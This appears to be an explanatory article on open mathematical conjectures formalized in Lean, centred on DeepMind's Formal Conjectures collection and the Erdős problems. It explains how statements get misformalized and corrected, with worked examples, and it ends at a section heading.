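# Open conjectures formalized in Lean: how the statements go wrong, how they are corrected, and how far AI results on them can be trusted

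## What is a formalized open conjecture, and who collects them?

A conjecture is a mathematical claim that nobody has yet proved or refuted. Mathematicians usually write a conjecture as an *informal statement*, in prose mixed with symbols, in a paper or on a problem website, and rely on readers to supply what it leaves out. A formalized conjecture, or *formal statement*, is the same claim written in a computer language with every condition spelled out, so that a program can check any proposed proof. Since 2025, volunteers and AI companies have written well over a thousand conjectures in a language called Lean, and AI systems now try to prove or disprove them in bulk.

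### What Lean checks

Lean is a programming language and a proof assistant. A user writes a theorem and its proof as code, and the software checks every step. Few people could state anything interesting in Lean from scratch, so nearly everyone builds on Mathlib, a shared library written by volunteers. It contains definitions (such as prime number, group and polynomial) and proved theorems about them. The Xena Project, which aims to get mathematics undergraduates using proof software, says its mathematicians cannot get anywhere without Mathlib.

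Lean uses a small core program, the *kernel*, to accept or reject proofs. Whatever produces a proof, however complicated or unreliable, must give the kernel a complete proof in the kernel's own language. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide to the kernel, makes this point about elaborate proof-writing programs. It applies equally to AI systems, so a reader has to trust only the kernel, not the AI.

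An open conjecture in Lean is a statement followed by the word `sorry`, a placeholder for the missing proof. Solving the conjecture means replacing `sorry` with a proof that Lean's kernel accepts. Until then, Lean accepts the theorem with a warning. The placeholder uses an axiom that, according to the *Axioms* chapter of the Lean manual, "can be used to prove anything", so a finished proof must not depend on it. A one-line command lists every axiom a proof depends on, which reveals any leftover `sorry`.

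That acceptance establishes only that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. According to Lean's reference manual, the software can show that someone has proved a statement, "but not whether it is the intended statement". The manual also describes a series of increasingly strict checks for proofs that might be deliberately deceptive. In the strictest, the person who sets the problem writes the statement in a separate trusted file, and several independently written kernels check the submitted proof. Even this check assumes, among other things, that no human made an error in the trusted statement.

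Lean does not check whether a theorem's name matches its statement, and beginners run into this early. In September 2023, Vega (2023) presented a supposed proof of a famous open problem in *Lean on Goldbach's conjecture*, a thread on the Lean community's chat server. The theorem was named `Goldbach_Proof`. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, read the code and replied that it proved only that if P and Q are true, then P and Q are true.

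### Goldbach's conjecture in one line

Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes: 4 = 2 + 2, 10 = 3 + 7, and so on. In the same thread Yury Kudryashov, a Mathlib contributor, told Vega what a real proof would have to fill in. With small changes of notation it is this:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) :
    ∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q := by
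  sorry
```

The first line introduces a natural number `n` and two assumptions, that `n` is even and that it is greater than 2. The claim after the colon is that there exist (∃) natural numbers `p` and `q` such that `p` is prime and (∧) `q` is prime and `n` is their sum. Mathlib defines `Even` and `Prime`. The version on Google DeepMind's *Goldbach's conjecture* page, part of the collection described below, has the same two assumptions.

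Without the hypothesis `(h₂ : 2 < n)`, the line still looks like Goldbach's conjecture, and Lean raises no error because the statement is well formed. But it is false, because 2 is even and any two primes add up to at least 4. (n = 0 is also a counterexample, since Lean's natural numbers begin at 0 and 0 is even.) A few lines of Lean turn this into a formal disproof, which the kernel would correctly accept. Someone who checked only the theorem's name and whether the kernel accepted the proof would conclude that a problem from 1742 had been solved.

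A slip can also make the statement trivially true. If "or" replaces the first "and", the choice p = 2, q = n − 2 satisfies the claim for every n in question. A proof of that statement would be no progress on Goldbach's conjecture.

People do leave the condition out. In November 2020 Ericson (2020), in *Goldbach's conjecture*, another thread on the chat server, posted a version of a textbook exercise that covered every even number, including 2. Ericson had also linked, in one message, to a supposed proof of the conjecture and to a Goldbach puzzle that Bhavik Mehta had put on a coding-exercise site. Alex Best answered that Goldbach's conjecture "when stated properly" was still open, and Mehta added that the puzzle was a bit of fun about checking the statement you are trying to prove. Mehta later worked at Google DeepMind and wrote some of the first statements for what became its collection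 of conjectures.

Such a slip is usually called a *misformalization*, meaning a formal statement that differs from what the mathematicians intended. *Formal Conjectures* (Firsching, Lezeau and colleagues, 2026), the paper that describes DeepMind's collection, defines it as an incorrect formal statement, and includes cases where the Lean author accurately copied an error in the source text. A formal statement that captures the intended claim is *faithful*. Anyone can see the difference with Goldbach, because the intended claim is famous and fits in a sentence, but most open problems are neither famous nor that short.

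### The Erdős problems website

Paul Erdős (1913–1996) was a Hungarian mathematician who travelled constantly and posed problems in papers and letters, often with a cash prize. The problems were scattered across more than a thousand papers. In early 2023 Thomas Bloom, a mathematician now at the University of Manchester, began listing them for personal use and put the list online as erdosproblems.com, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). The site began with a couple of hundred problems and had nearly a thousand by August 2025, when Bloom added a comment section under each one. The comments soon drew a community of professionals and amateurs who worked on the problems together. Willems's *Erdős problems in the AI era* counts 1,221 problems in the site's database on 17 October 2026, 576 resolved and 645 unresolved.

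AI companies noticed the list too. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* calls the problems "something of a central benchmark" for AI in mathematics, though an informal one, so it matters what "open" means on the Erdős Problems site. The label means less than a newcomer would think. Each open problem carries a disclaimer that the label reflects the site owner's current belief and that existing literature may settle the problem. In practice, as Sawhney and Sellke explain in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025), "open" means roughly that at least one professional mathematician searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

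A problem labelled open may already have been solved. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto posted an AI-generated proof of Problem 333. To the best of his and fellow AI enthusiast Liam Price's knowledge, it was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. A few hours later, Quanta Magazine reports, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. The same thing happens in large studies. A team led by Google DeepMind ran an AI system on 700 problems labelled "Open" and found four new solutions and nine old, forgotten ones. *From Solvers to Research (2026)*, a review of AI work on research mathematics, warns against reading 13 out of 700 as a success rate, partly because nobody had independently confirmed that all 700 were open.

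The label also involves some taste. In *Open Erdös Problems Milestone*, a chat thread among people formalizing the list, Huschenbeth (2026) asked in February which of the site's status labels should count as open. Some problems have the label "decidable", which means that a finite computation would settle them in principle, although it may be far too long for anyone to run. Bloom replied that the status is only ever a summary, and that for many problems, when they count as solved is a matter of taste. Bloom's example was a claim that someone has proved for all large integers, leaving only a finite computation.

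The wording on the site is often not Erdős's own, which further complicates translating the problems into Lean. Bloom says in the site's FAQ that he has reworded statements that were hard to follow or too long, and he asks readers to tell him if a rewording has accidentally changed the content. Sometimes Erdős's own statement is incomplete. In Problem 872, two players take turns picking integers, one trying to make the game last and the other trying to end it quickly, but Erdős never specified who goes first. Anyone formalizing the problem in Lean has to choose a first player or cover both cases.

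### Formal Conjectures

Google DeepMind opened its collection, Formal Conjectures, to the public in May 2025. Anyone can propose a statement, and human reviewers check it before it is added. Libraries of formal theorems with proofs were already growing quickly, but there was little that contained only statements of unsolved problems. The project's introduction on Reservoir, Lean's package index, gives three reasons to fill this gap. The statements could serve as a benchmark for AI provers, writing them could clarify what conjectures mean, and the attempt would show which definitions Mathlib still lacked.

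The same page warns that formalizing a statement without its proof is "inherently challenging" and that subtle inaccuracies can creep in. Errors in a theorem's statement usually come to light when someone tries to prove it and the proof fails in a particular case, such as n = 2. An open conjecture has no known proof to provide this check. The project planned to find suspicious statements through careful human review and periodic runs of AlphaProof, DeepMind's AI prover for Lean.

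Jason Rute asked why a collection of open conjectures also contained solved problems. Moritz Firsching (2025) replied in *Discussion*, the chat thread that opened with the launch on 28 May. He said that solved problems belong there if they come from a list such as Erdős's or are variants of an open problem, and that one purpose is to stress-test the definitions. If a definition is wrong, a known theorem that uses it may turn out to be false. "Solved" here means that experts accept a solution on paper. Buzzard added that proving many of these solved problems in Lean, such as Fermat's Last Theorem, would be a real achievement.

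Kim Morrison regretted that every conjecture ended in `sorry`, since Lean has a tidier way to record a claim as wanted but unproved. Eric Wieser, one of the project's developers, said the choice was mainly due to inertia, because existing benchmarks already used `sorry` and AI provers could use the new collection without changes.

Buzzard and Alex Kontorovich debated who should write the statements. Kontorovich had asked Anthropic's Claude to formalize the Bateman–Horn conjecture, a prediction about how often polynomials take prime values, and it got the statement nearly right on the first attempt. Buzzard still would "never trust AI to state definitions and conjectures because there are no guardrails", and argued that the gain is unclear if humans must check every symbol anyway. Kontorovich agreed that the AI's statements couldn't be trusted, but found editing a statement much easier than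 writing one.

The collection has grown fast. The paper's first version, from May 2026, counted 2,615 formal statements, of which 1,029 were open conjectures and 836 were solved problems. The revised version has 7,559:

| Source | Total | Open | Solved | Supporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős problems | 3,424 | 827 | 1,943 | 654 |
| OEIS (encyclopedia of integer sequences) | 1,800 | 190 | 155 | 1,455 |
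| Wikipedia | 879 | 286 | 277 | 316 |
| Papers | 360 | 97 | 138 | 125 |
| Ben Green's list of open problems | 284 | 98 | 146 | 40 |
| arXiv preprints | 240 | 36 | 86 | 118 |
| All other sources | 572 | 108 | 178 | 286 |
| **Total** | **7,559** | **1,642** | **2,923** | **2,994** |

Most of the "supporting" statements (2,144) are *test statements*, easy facts used to check whether a definition behaves as it should, and nearly all of these have proofs. The rest are textbook exercises and basic lemmas about new definitions. The total number of statements therefore overstates the number of targets for AI. That total almost tripled between the two versions, but open conjectures account for only about one in eight of the additions, and four-fifths of the OEIS entries are supporting material.

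The table also counts statements rather than problems. Firsching and colleagues encourage contributors to add special cases, generalizations and alternative readings, each as a separate theorem. The collection can therefore hold 827 open statements from a website with only 645 unresolved problems, even though some of those problems have no formal version.

Most of the 7,559 statements are in number theory or combinatorics (the mathematics of counting and of finite arrangements). The number theory tag appears on 4,689 and the combinatorics tag on 2,372, with some overlap; convex and discrete geometry comes next with 371. This is partly because of the sources the contributors used. Erdős worked largely in these two fields, and an encyclopedia of integer sequences yields questions about integers. Firsching and colleagues acknowledge a bias toward Erdős problems and famous conjectures, and plan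 to draw more on computer science and physics.

The other reason is Mathlib. Stating Goldbach's conjecture requires only evenness, primes and addition, which have been in the library for years. A conjecture of Robin Hartshorne's, also in the collection, concerns vector bundles on projective space, so someone has to define those objects correctly in Lean before anyone can state it. Where Mathlib has no suitable definition, contributors write their own, and the project now has 251 files of such additions. Each new definition extends what the collection can express, but a reviewer has to make sure it is right for the conjecture built on it to mean what it should.

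## How is a statement written, checked and corrected?

According to Google DeepMind's *Ways to contribute*, a newcomer who wants to add a conjecture to Formal Conjectures signs Google's contributor agreement and opens an *issue*, a public note on the code-hosting site GitHub, describing the planned statement. The newcomer then writes the Lean file in a personal copy of the collection, checks that everything compiles, and submits a *pull request*, a proposed change that reviewers discuss and then accept or send back. An issue needs only references and a precise informal statement, so people who don't write Lean can open one and leave the file to someone else.

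Erdős Problem 978 is a useful example of this process because its statement went wrong in several ways. It concerns polynomials with whole-number coefficients, such as x³ + 2. A polynomial is irreducible if it does not factor into simpler ones, and its degree k is the highest power of x in it. A number is *j-power-free* if no j-th power greater than 1 divides it. For example, 12 is 3-power-free but not 2-power-free (usually called squarefree), because 4 divides it. Part of Problem 978 asks whether, for an irreducible polynomial f of degree k, f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n.

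### The parts of a statement

Here is an early version of that question from Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978*, with the notation tidied and the tags for an open problem in number theory:

```lean
/-- Are there infinitely many n for which f(n) is (k - 2)-power-free? -/
@[category research open, AMS 11]
theorem erdos_978 : answer(sorry) ↔
    ∀ f : ℤ[X], Irreducible f → 2 < f.natDegree →
      (¬ ∃ p : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ ∀ n : ℕ, p ^ (f.natDegree - 1) ∣ f.eval n) →
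      {n : ℕ | Powerfree (f.natDegree - 2) (f.eval n)}.Infinite := by
  sorry
```

The text between `/--` and `-/` is a comment for human readers. It has no effect on the theorem, so it can disagree with the code without causing an error. Each file must link to the source of the problem.

The category tag `research open` means that the mathematical community has not yet accepted a solution. Every statement has exactly one category. People assign it and Lean does not check it, so someone has to change the tag when a problem is solved. The subject tag `AMS 11` uses a standard classification of mathematics, in which 11 stands for number theory. Every statement needs at least one subject tag.

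The mathematical statement follows the word `theorem`. It concerns any irreducible polynomial f of degree k > 2. The hypothesis is that there is no prime p for which p^(k − 1) divides every value of f, and the conclusion is that f(n) is (k − 2)-power-free for infinitely many n. The last `sorry` stands in for the proof.

`Irreducible` comes from Mathlib. Sometimes a definition is in Mathlib but too new to use. In June 2025 Seewoo Lee wanted to state a conjecture of Vandiver's, but the definition he needed had entered Mathlib only two weeks earlier and was not yet in the version the collection used. In the launch thread that Firsching opened, Eric Wieser advised copying over definitions of about ten lines or fewer, with a link to the original.

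### Questions whose answer nobody knows

The Lean version of Goldbach's conjecture states it directly, but Problem 978 is a question, so whoever solves it has to supply an answer as well as a proof. When the collection opened, contributors marked the place for the answer with `answer(sorry)`. Wieser's rule was to use this marker when the English version of a problem is an instruction or ends with a question mark.

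Firsching and colleagues illustrate this with the Hadwiger–Nelson problem in their introduction to the project. The problem is to find the smallest number of colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart share a colour. Mathematicians know only that the answer is 5, 6 or 7.

```lean
theorem HadwigerNelsonProblem :
    UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber = answer(sorry) := by
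  sorry
```

A solver replaces the first `sorry` with a number and the second with a proof that the number is right.

Lean can check that proof, but not whether the answer is informative. Suppose a problem asks which natural numbers have some property P. A solver could answer "the set of natural numbers with property P". The theorem would then say that this set equals itself, and the kernel would accept a one-word proof, although the answer adds nothing to the question. Google DeepMind's *The answer( ) elaborator*, the documentation of the feature, leaves this judgement to human mathematicians. A program probably could not make it by a fixed rule, since the same formula may be an informative answer to one question and only a restatement of another.

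The wrapper did solve a smaller problem, which was that a solver could change the question by choosing the answer. In Lean, 1 / 2 * 2 is 1 for fractions but 0 for natural numbers, because division of natural numbers rounds down. With a bare `sorry` on the other side of the equals sign, Lean would determine the kind of number only after the answer was filled in. Writing `answer(sorry)` instead made Lean determine it beforehand.

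Yes-or-no questions caused more trouble. Contributors wrote them as `P ↔ answer(sorry)`, where ↔ means "if and only if", and a solver was to fill in `True` or `False`. But P itself also fits the gap, and "P if and only if P" is true whatever P says. A subtler difficulty arises over what the answer applies to. Here is Goldbach's conjecture posed as a question in a natural but wrong way:

```lean
theorem goldbach (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even n) (h₂ : 2 < n) :
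    (∃ p q : ℕ, p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ n = p + q) ↔ answer(sorry) := by
  sorry
```

With `True` in the gap, this is Goldbach's conjecture. With `False`, it says that *no* even number above 2 is a sum of two primes, which is false because 4 = 2 + 2. So if the conjecture fails for even one number, neither version can be proved. The correct version puts "for every n" inside the brackets, to the left of the ↔.

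By November 2026 the project had moved to a different design. Firsching and colleagues give two reasons: to avoid this kind of trap, and to make life easier for outside tools that check whether a submitted proof matches the original statement. Filling in `answer(sorry)` changes the text of the theorem, which is awkward for a tool that compares the two texts. In the new design the answer has its own line:

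```lean
def hadwigerNelson.answer : ℕ∞ := sorry

@[question value]
theorem hadwigerNelson :
    UnitDistancePlaneGraph.chromaticNumber = hadwigerNelson.answer := by
  sorry
```

The first line sets the answer's type (ℕ∞ is the natural numbers together with infinity), and the theorem stays the same whatever the answer is. To test an AI system on a solved problem, an examiner can hide the known answer by changing that line back to `sorry`.

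A yes-or-no question is now tagged `@[question]` and written directly as P. A solver may prove P or its negation, and if the answer is no, the negation replaces P in the collection. For Goldbach, the negation is that some even number above 2 is not a sum of two primes. Yes-or-no questions no longer allow a trivial answer, because the statement has no blank to fill in. Questions that ask for a number or a set still need a person to judge the answer.

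The older design could also mislead readers of the project's website. By default, the software treated an unanswered yes-or-no question as if the answer were `True`. A later page for Problem 978 therefore begins the question with "True", although nobody has settled it.

### What each check can catch

Without proofs to expose faulty statements, the project relies on several other checks. Before the launch, people outside the project audited the statements, since an outsider may notice mistakes that the writer no longer sees. In *The Formal Conjectures repo*, a set of talk slides from after the launch, Firsching (2025) counted 448 open conjectures and 334 solved problems. The collection now has 4,565 statements in those two categories, so more than four-fifths of them were added too late for that audit.

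Every new statement goes through human review. This is the most flexible check, because a reviewer who knows the field can ask whether the source really meant what it says, but it depends on the reviewer's attention. Even a very good mathematician can miss an error, as happened in a separate Lean project about prime numbers. Tao (2026) recounts in *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* that the coding assistant GitHub Copilot translated an inequality containing n^(3/2) using natural-number division, in which 3/2 is 1, so the formula meant n^1. Tao took the blame for not reviewing the translation carefully enough. The mistake came to light only after AlphaProof had quickly proved the wrong inequality.

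The whole collection must compile, which rules out undefined names and invalid expressions, and small programs called linters check it against the project's style rules. These automatic checks can't detect a well-formed statement with the wrong meaning, such as Tao's inequality, which compiled without error.

Definitions can be checked with the 2,144 test statements and with 608 others that develop the basic theory of a new definition. For example, the values of Ramanujan's tau function are the coefficients in the expansion of a certain infinite product, and the second value is −24. Anyone who defines the function in Lean can therefore try to prove that τ(2) = −24. If the proof fails, the definition may be wrong. A test statement is useful only if it is proved, but when Alex Kontorovich looked at the file in June 2025, τ(2) = −24 still ended in `sorry`. The infinite product was faithful to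 the mathematics but awkward to compute with. Junyan Xu had proposed a finite product that gives the same values, and suggested adding it alongside the original with a proof that the two agree.

Contributors can also check formal statements by proving that one conjecture implies another. For example, the Bateman–Horn conjecture should imply Schinzel's hypothesis H almost immediately. Paul Lezeau, one of the maintainers, said that formalizing such implications is often a good way to spot errors, since an error can block a proof that ought to be easy. Neither method establishes whether the conjecture itself uses a definition correctly. In Problem 978, the definition of `Powerfree` can pass every test while the condition on the degree is wrong.

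An AI comparison of the Lean code with the source text is meant to find conditions that the author dropped or changed in translation. For example, Open-access mathematical research insights' *Problem #978* reproduces the Erdős Problems page as it stood on 19 January 2026. That wording excludes degrees that are powers of 2, but the early Lean version does not, so a comparison could find the difference. However, both texts allow degree 3, which makes the claim false, and a comparison cannot reveal an error that appears in both.

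AlphaProof can reveal such errors because it works from the Lean statement alone. The project runs it on each statement and on the statement's negation. Firsching's rule of thumb is that if either is trivial to prove, the statement is probably wrong. A trivial proof is only a reason to check the statement again, however. Firsching had warned at the launch that some open variants would be easy for a computer because a finite calculation could settle them.

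If AlphaProof neither proves nor disproves a statement, that is only weak evidence that the statement is correct. In tests reported in the first version of the project's paper, AlphaProof, with its larger search budget, proved 50% of a random sample of 100 statements that were not open. Half of the sample were solved research problems, and the rest were textbook exercises, tests and basic facts. AlphaProof will therefore also miss disproofs of many flawed conjectures. A newer DeepMind system proved 66%. Better provers will find more of the errors that make a statement easy to prove or disprove, but not those that leave it as hard as the original conjecture.

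### The route of a correction

A reader who suspects an error opens an issue, writes in the project's chat or comments on the problem's website. Someone then submits a pull request with new Lean text, a reviewer checks it against the source, and a maintainer merges it into the collection. If the source is wrong, someone also needs to tell whoever maintains it. In June 2025 Firsching said that correcting a faulty statement, even a single typo, was enough to earn a place on the list of authors.

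Some reports get a quick response. On 12 February 2026, Brian Nugent wrote in Huschenbeth's *Issue Agent Feedback Topic* (2026) that issue 2251, written by an AI program that drafts proposals, contained a definition that made no sense and a "conjecture" that was simply true. Franz Huschenbeth, who looked after the program, answered two minutes later. The issue was still a prose proposal, and errors found at that stage take the least work to fix.

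Other errors went uncorrected for much longer. GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in a single sequence, so the numbers give rough dates. Firsching and colleagues cite two corrections to Erdős Problem 274, numbers 1262 and 5805, and four to Problem 128, numbers 1151, 1390, 4119 and 4501. The sequence had reached at least 2251 by 12 February 2026, so the fixes with lower numbers came before that date, and the others probably came months after them. In both cases reviewers had examined the statement and accepted a correction while another error remained.

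Some errors can't be dated this way. In a February 2026 chat thread, *Issue for already formalized problems*, Huschenbeth counted about 100 formalized Erdős problems without an issue. Firsching explained that quite a few probably had no pull request either, because they were already in the collection when it opened. Huschenbeth created the missing issues within a day, so the dates on those issues don't show how old the statements are.

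### Problem 978: one condition after another

Firsching and colleagues use Problem 978 to show how a statement improves under attack, as successive attempts added hypotheses to the informal problem. Some simple polynomials show why it needed them. All three in this table satisfy every condition in the early Lean version, and for none of them is the conclusion true:

| Degree k | Polynomial | Why the claim fails | Condition that excludes it |
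|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | x³ + 2 | A 1-power-free value would have to be 1 or −1, and n³ + 2 is neither for any natural number n | k is greater than 3 |
| 4 | x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3) + 4 | Every value is a multiple of 4, so none is squarefree | k is not a power of 2 |
| 5 | x(x−1)(x−2)(x−3)(x−4) + 240 | Every value is a multiple of 8 = 2³, so none is 3-power-free | No (k − 2)-th power greater than 1 divides every value |

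The first row is an unintended edge case. For a cubic, k − 2 is 1, so the condition becomes "not divisible by any first power greater than 1", which almost no number meets. A human reader would skip the case without noticing it. The wording on the Erdős Problems site still included it in January 2026.

A later version of Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 978* adds the conditions in the first two rows and requires the leading coefficient (the number in front of the highest power of x) to be positive. The positivity requirement brings the Lean text closer to the source but does not rule out any counterexamples, because changing the sign of a polynomial does not change what divides its values.

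Even this version does not exclude the polynomial in the third row. The later Lean text still assumes only that no prime has a (k − 1)-th power dividing every value. For degree 5 that means a fourth power, and the polynomial meets the condition because its value at x = 5 is 360, which is not a multiple of 16. The product of five consecutive integers is always a multiple of 120, so every value of the polynomial is too, and is therefore a multiple of 8. Firsching and colleagues use k − 2 in place of k − 1, which excludes the polynomial because 8 is a third power.

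The slip is easy to make because Problem 978 begins with a related question about (k − 1)-power-free values, for which k − 1 is the right exponent. The same page states a known theorem about (k − 2)-power-free values for degree 9 and above, again with k − 1 in the condition, and degree 9 has the same gap. A full Lean proof of that theorem would have exposed the mistake. Solved problems can test a statement this way only when somebody formalizes the proof, and this proof is difficult.

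Some conditions went missing because mathematicians state them once at the start of a paper and don't repeat them in each question. Erdős (1953) stated in the opening lines of *Arithmetical Properties of Polynomials*, the paper behind the problem, that every polynomial in it would have a positive leading coefficient and coefficients with no common factor. Anyone who copies a single question from such a paper has to add those conditions. Omitting the second one is harmless here, because in Lean an irreducible polynomial over the integers cannot have coefficients with a common factor. Taking out that factor would count as a factorization of the polynomial.

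The site introduces the last question under Problem 978, whether n⁴ + 2 is squarefree for infinitely many n, with the words "In particular". But the general question, as worded, excludes polynomials whose degree is a power of 2, so n⁴ + 2, which has degree 4, is not a particular case of it. The Lean file states the question about n⁴ + 2 separately.

### Problem 730: a remark that turned into a theorem

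Erdős Problem 730 is about the central binomial coefficient of n, the number of ways to choose n objects from 2n. The problem is to determine whether there are infinitely many pairs n < m whose coefficients have the same prime divisors. Two such pairs are (87, 88) and (607, 608). According to a remark attached to the problem, every known example had m = n + 1.

Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 730* includes this remark as a Lean theorem that if n and m form such a pair, then m = n + 1. The theorem leaves out the word "known" because Lean has no way to express what mathematicians know. As a result, it makes a claim about all pairs, when the remark only described a list of examples.

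AlphaProof disproved it with the pair 10003 and 10005, which takes very little computing to check. Going from n to n + 1 multiplies the central binomial coefficient by 2(2n + 1)/(n + 1). After two such steps, from 10003 to 10005, the only odd primes that could divide one coefficient but not the other are those that divide 20007, 20009, 10004 or 10005. There are eleven of these primes, and each divides both coefficients. The prime 2 divides every central binomial coefficient, an easy fact that the Lean file includes as a companion statement.

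AlphaProof's disproof exposed a fault in the Lean statement and found one more pair, but it left the actual question open, since one more pair doesn't settle whether there are infinitely many. It also led to improvements in the source. By 16 January 2026 the Erdős Problems page, in a copy kept by Open-access mathematical research insights, listed 10003, 10004 and 10005 as three numbers whose coefficients all share the same prime divisors. The page also included a new open question, whether a pair exists for every possible gap.

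### Why released versions keep their errors

Corrections go into the live collection as soon as a maintainer merges them. This helps anyone who wants to work on a problem, but it makes AI systems hard to compare. If one system attempts Problem 978 before a correction and another attempts it afterwards, they have worked on different problems under the same name.

The project therefore releases a numbered snapshot every few months and never changes it. A name such as `bench-v1-lean4.27.0` identifies both the set of problems and the version of Lean. The Lean version also fixes the version of Mathlib, and a change to a Mathlib definition can alter what a conjecture means even if the conjecture's own code stays the same. When only the Lean version in the name goes up, the problems stay the same. The project saves corrections for the next problem set, such as `bench-v2`.

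Old snapshots keep known errors. `bench-v1` also keeps the `answer(sorry)` format, which the live collection has abandoned. Someone who solves a problem from a snapshot should compare the snapshot's statement with the current version before announcing a result.

For quicker comparisons, the project publishes frozen subsets of 100 statements each. The first two, one of open problems and one of everything else, are random samples. A subset keeps the same members in each new snapshot, but their wording may change and an open problem may become a solved one. Anyone reporting a score therefore needs to name both the subset and the snapshot. For the second subset of open problems, the project chose statements for their mathematical importance and for high confidence that the Lean text is correct, instead of sampling at random.

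## What kinds of mistake do the statements contain?

Firsching and colleagues count 291 misformalizations that contributors to Formal Conjectures have fixed, and sort them by where the error arose. At the *translation* level, the informal statement was accurate and explicit, and whoever wrote the Lean got it wrong. At the *underspecified* level, the informal statement was accurate but left out something the reader had to supply. At the *source* level, the text itself did not say what its author meant. Within these levels they distinguish six types:

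| Level | Type | What went wrong | Fixed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | Syntactic | Lean groups the symbols differently from the way the author read them | 9 | 3.1% |
| Translation | Semantic | A Lean type, operation or definition behaves differently from the mathematical idea | 103 | 35.4% |
| Translation | Misrepresentation | The Lean has the wrong quantifier or connective, or lacks a condition that the source states | 140 | 48.1% |
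| Underspecified | Implicit conventions | The source relies on a condition that specialists take for granted | 23 | 7.9% |
| Source | Reporting | The statement changed as people repeated it in print or online | 15 | 5.2% |
| Source | Mathematical | The source contains a real mathematical error or is plainly not what its author intended | 1 | 0.3% |

These types classify mistakes by cause, and mistakes of the same type can have different effects. A mistake can make a statement trivially true or trivially false, turn it into a different hard problem, or change nothing that matters. For a yes-or-no question, "trivially true" means that the question as formalized has an easy "yes" answer, and "trivially false" means that it has an easy "no".

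### A misplaced bracket

In Erdős Problem 1054, f(n) is the smallest number m whose k smallest divisors add up to n, for some k. For example, f(7) = 4, because 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 and no smaller m works. Part of the problem is to determine whether the upper limit (*limsup*) of f(n)/n is infinite, which means that the ratio exceeds any given bound for infinitely many n.

The early Lean version, which appears in Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 1054*, had a bracket in the wrong place. Here is the relevant part before and after the correction, simplified, with `⊤` for infinity:

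```lean
limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n = ⊤) atTop      -- before
limsup (fun n ↦ f n / n) atTop = ⊤      -- after
```

In the corrected line, Lean takes the upper limit of the ratios f(n)/n and compares it with infinity. In the early line, `= ⊤` is inside the bracket, so Lean takes the upper limit of a sequence of claims, one for each n, that f(n)/n *equals* infinity. Lean allows this because it ranks "true" above "false", and the upper limit is "true" if infinitely many of the claims are. But f(n)/n is always finite, so none of the claims is true. (The sequence 1, 2, 3, … also has an infinite upper limit but no infinite term.) The answer to the question as written was therefore an easy "no".

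The intended question is hard, and its answer may be the opposite of the answer to the early Lean statement. In June 2026 Principia Math announced a proof that the upper limit is infinite, with a Lean version that assumes two classical results of number theory. *Erdős Problem #1054* (2026), a write-up of the online discussion, lists the proof as a claimed solution but does not check it. If the proof is correct, a prover that settled the early Lean statement would have given the wrong answer to the intended question.

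Both versions of the line also begin by requiring that some set A contain almost all natural numbers. This requirement seems to be left over from a neighbouring part of the problem. Nothing after it mentions A, and the set of all natural numbers satisfies it, so the mistake is harmless.

### When Lean means something different

Semantic errors come from differences between Lean and ordinary mathematics that are easy to forget. As in the Goldbach example, Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and subtraction of natural numbers never goes below 0, so 3 − 5 = 0. A Lean function must also return a value for every input, even where the mathematical function has none. In Problem 1054, no m gives the total 2, since the smallest divisor is always 1 and adding the next gives at least 3. No m gives 5 either. Lean's f returns 0 at both, which programmers call a junk value. Google DeepMind's file records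 each case in a separate statement, and these two values can't affect an upper limit.

Other cases did more harm. One definition was meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd:

```lean
∀ i : ℕ, Odd (f.coeff i)              -- before
∀ i ∈ f.support, Odd (f.coeff i)      -- after
```

In Lean, a polynomial has a coefficient for every natural number i, so x² + 3x + 1 has the three coefficients written on paper and a coefficient of 0 for x³, x⁴ and every higher power. Since 0 is even, no polynomial met the early definition, which required every coefficient to be odd. Under that definition, "every polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" is trivially true, because there are no such polynomials to check, while "some polynomial with odd coefficients has property P" is trivially false.

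The corrected definition requires only the nonzero coefficients, which Lean calls the support, to be odd. This solves the problem with high powers, but it also admits x² + 1, whose coefficient of x is 0. If a source means that every coefficient up to the degree is odd, the corrected definition covers too many polynomials. A conjecture that uses it is then a different problem from the intended one, and possibly just as hard.

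The number 0 also caused a mistake in a definition about groups. A group is a set whose elements can be combined and undone, like the integers under addition. To measure a group's growth, mathematicians choose a finite set of elements that generates it and count the elements within n steps of the starting point. For the integers with steps of +1 and −1, the count is 2n + 1. A group has *polynomial growth* if the count is at most C·nᵈ for some fixed C and d.

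The early Lean version required this inequality for every natural number n, including 0. At n = 0 the count is 1, because it includes only the starting point, but C·0ᵈ is 0 whenever d is at least 1. The inequality can therefore hold only if d = 0, since Lean sets 0⁰ = 1. The bound is then a constant, which only finite groups can satisfy. The Lean definition of polynomial growth therefore applied only to finite groups and wrongly excluded the integers.

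This error makes one direction of Gromov's theorem trivial and the other false. The theorem is that a finitely generated group has polynomial growth exactly when it has a nilpotent subgroup of finite index (roughly, when it is close to commutative). Under the faulty definition, only finite groups have polynomial growth. Every finite group has such a subgroup, so the forward direction is trivial. The converse is false because the integers have such a subgroup but are infinite. Requiring the inequality only for n > 0 fixed the definition.

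Statements in other collections also go wrong at 0. *Language models resolving OEIS conjectures* (McNeil, 2026) describes an OEIS conjecture that a certain a(n) is defined for every positive integer n. The Lean version covered all natural numbers, including 0, and an AI system disproved it with n = 0. The AI-written summary added that this did not refute the original conjecture.

### Erdős 274: a partition that covers too little

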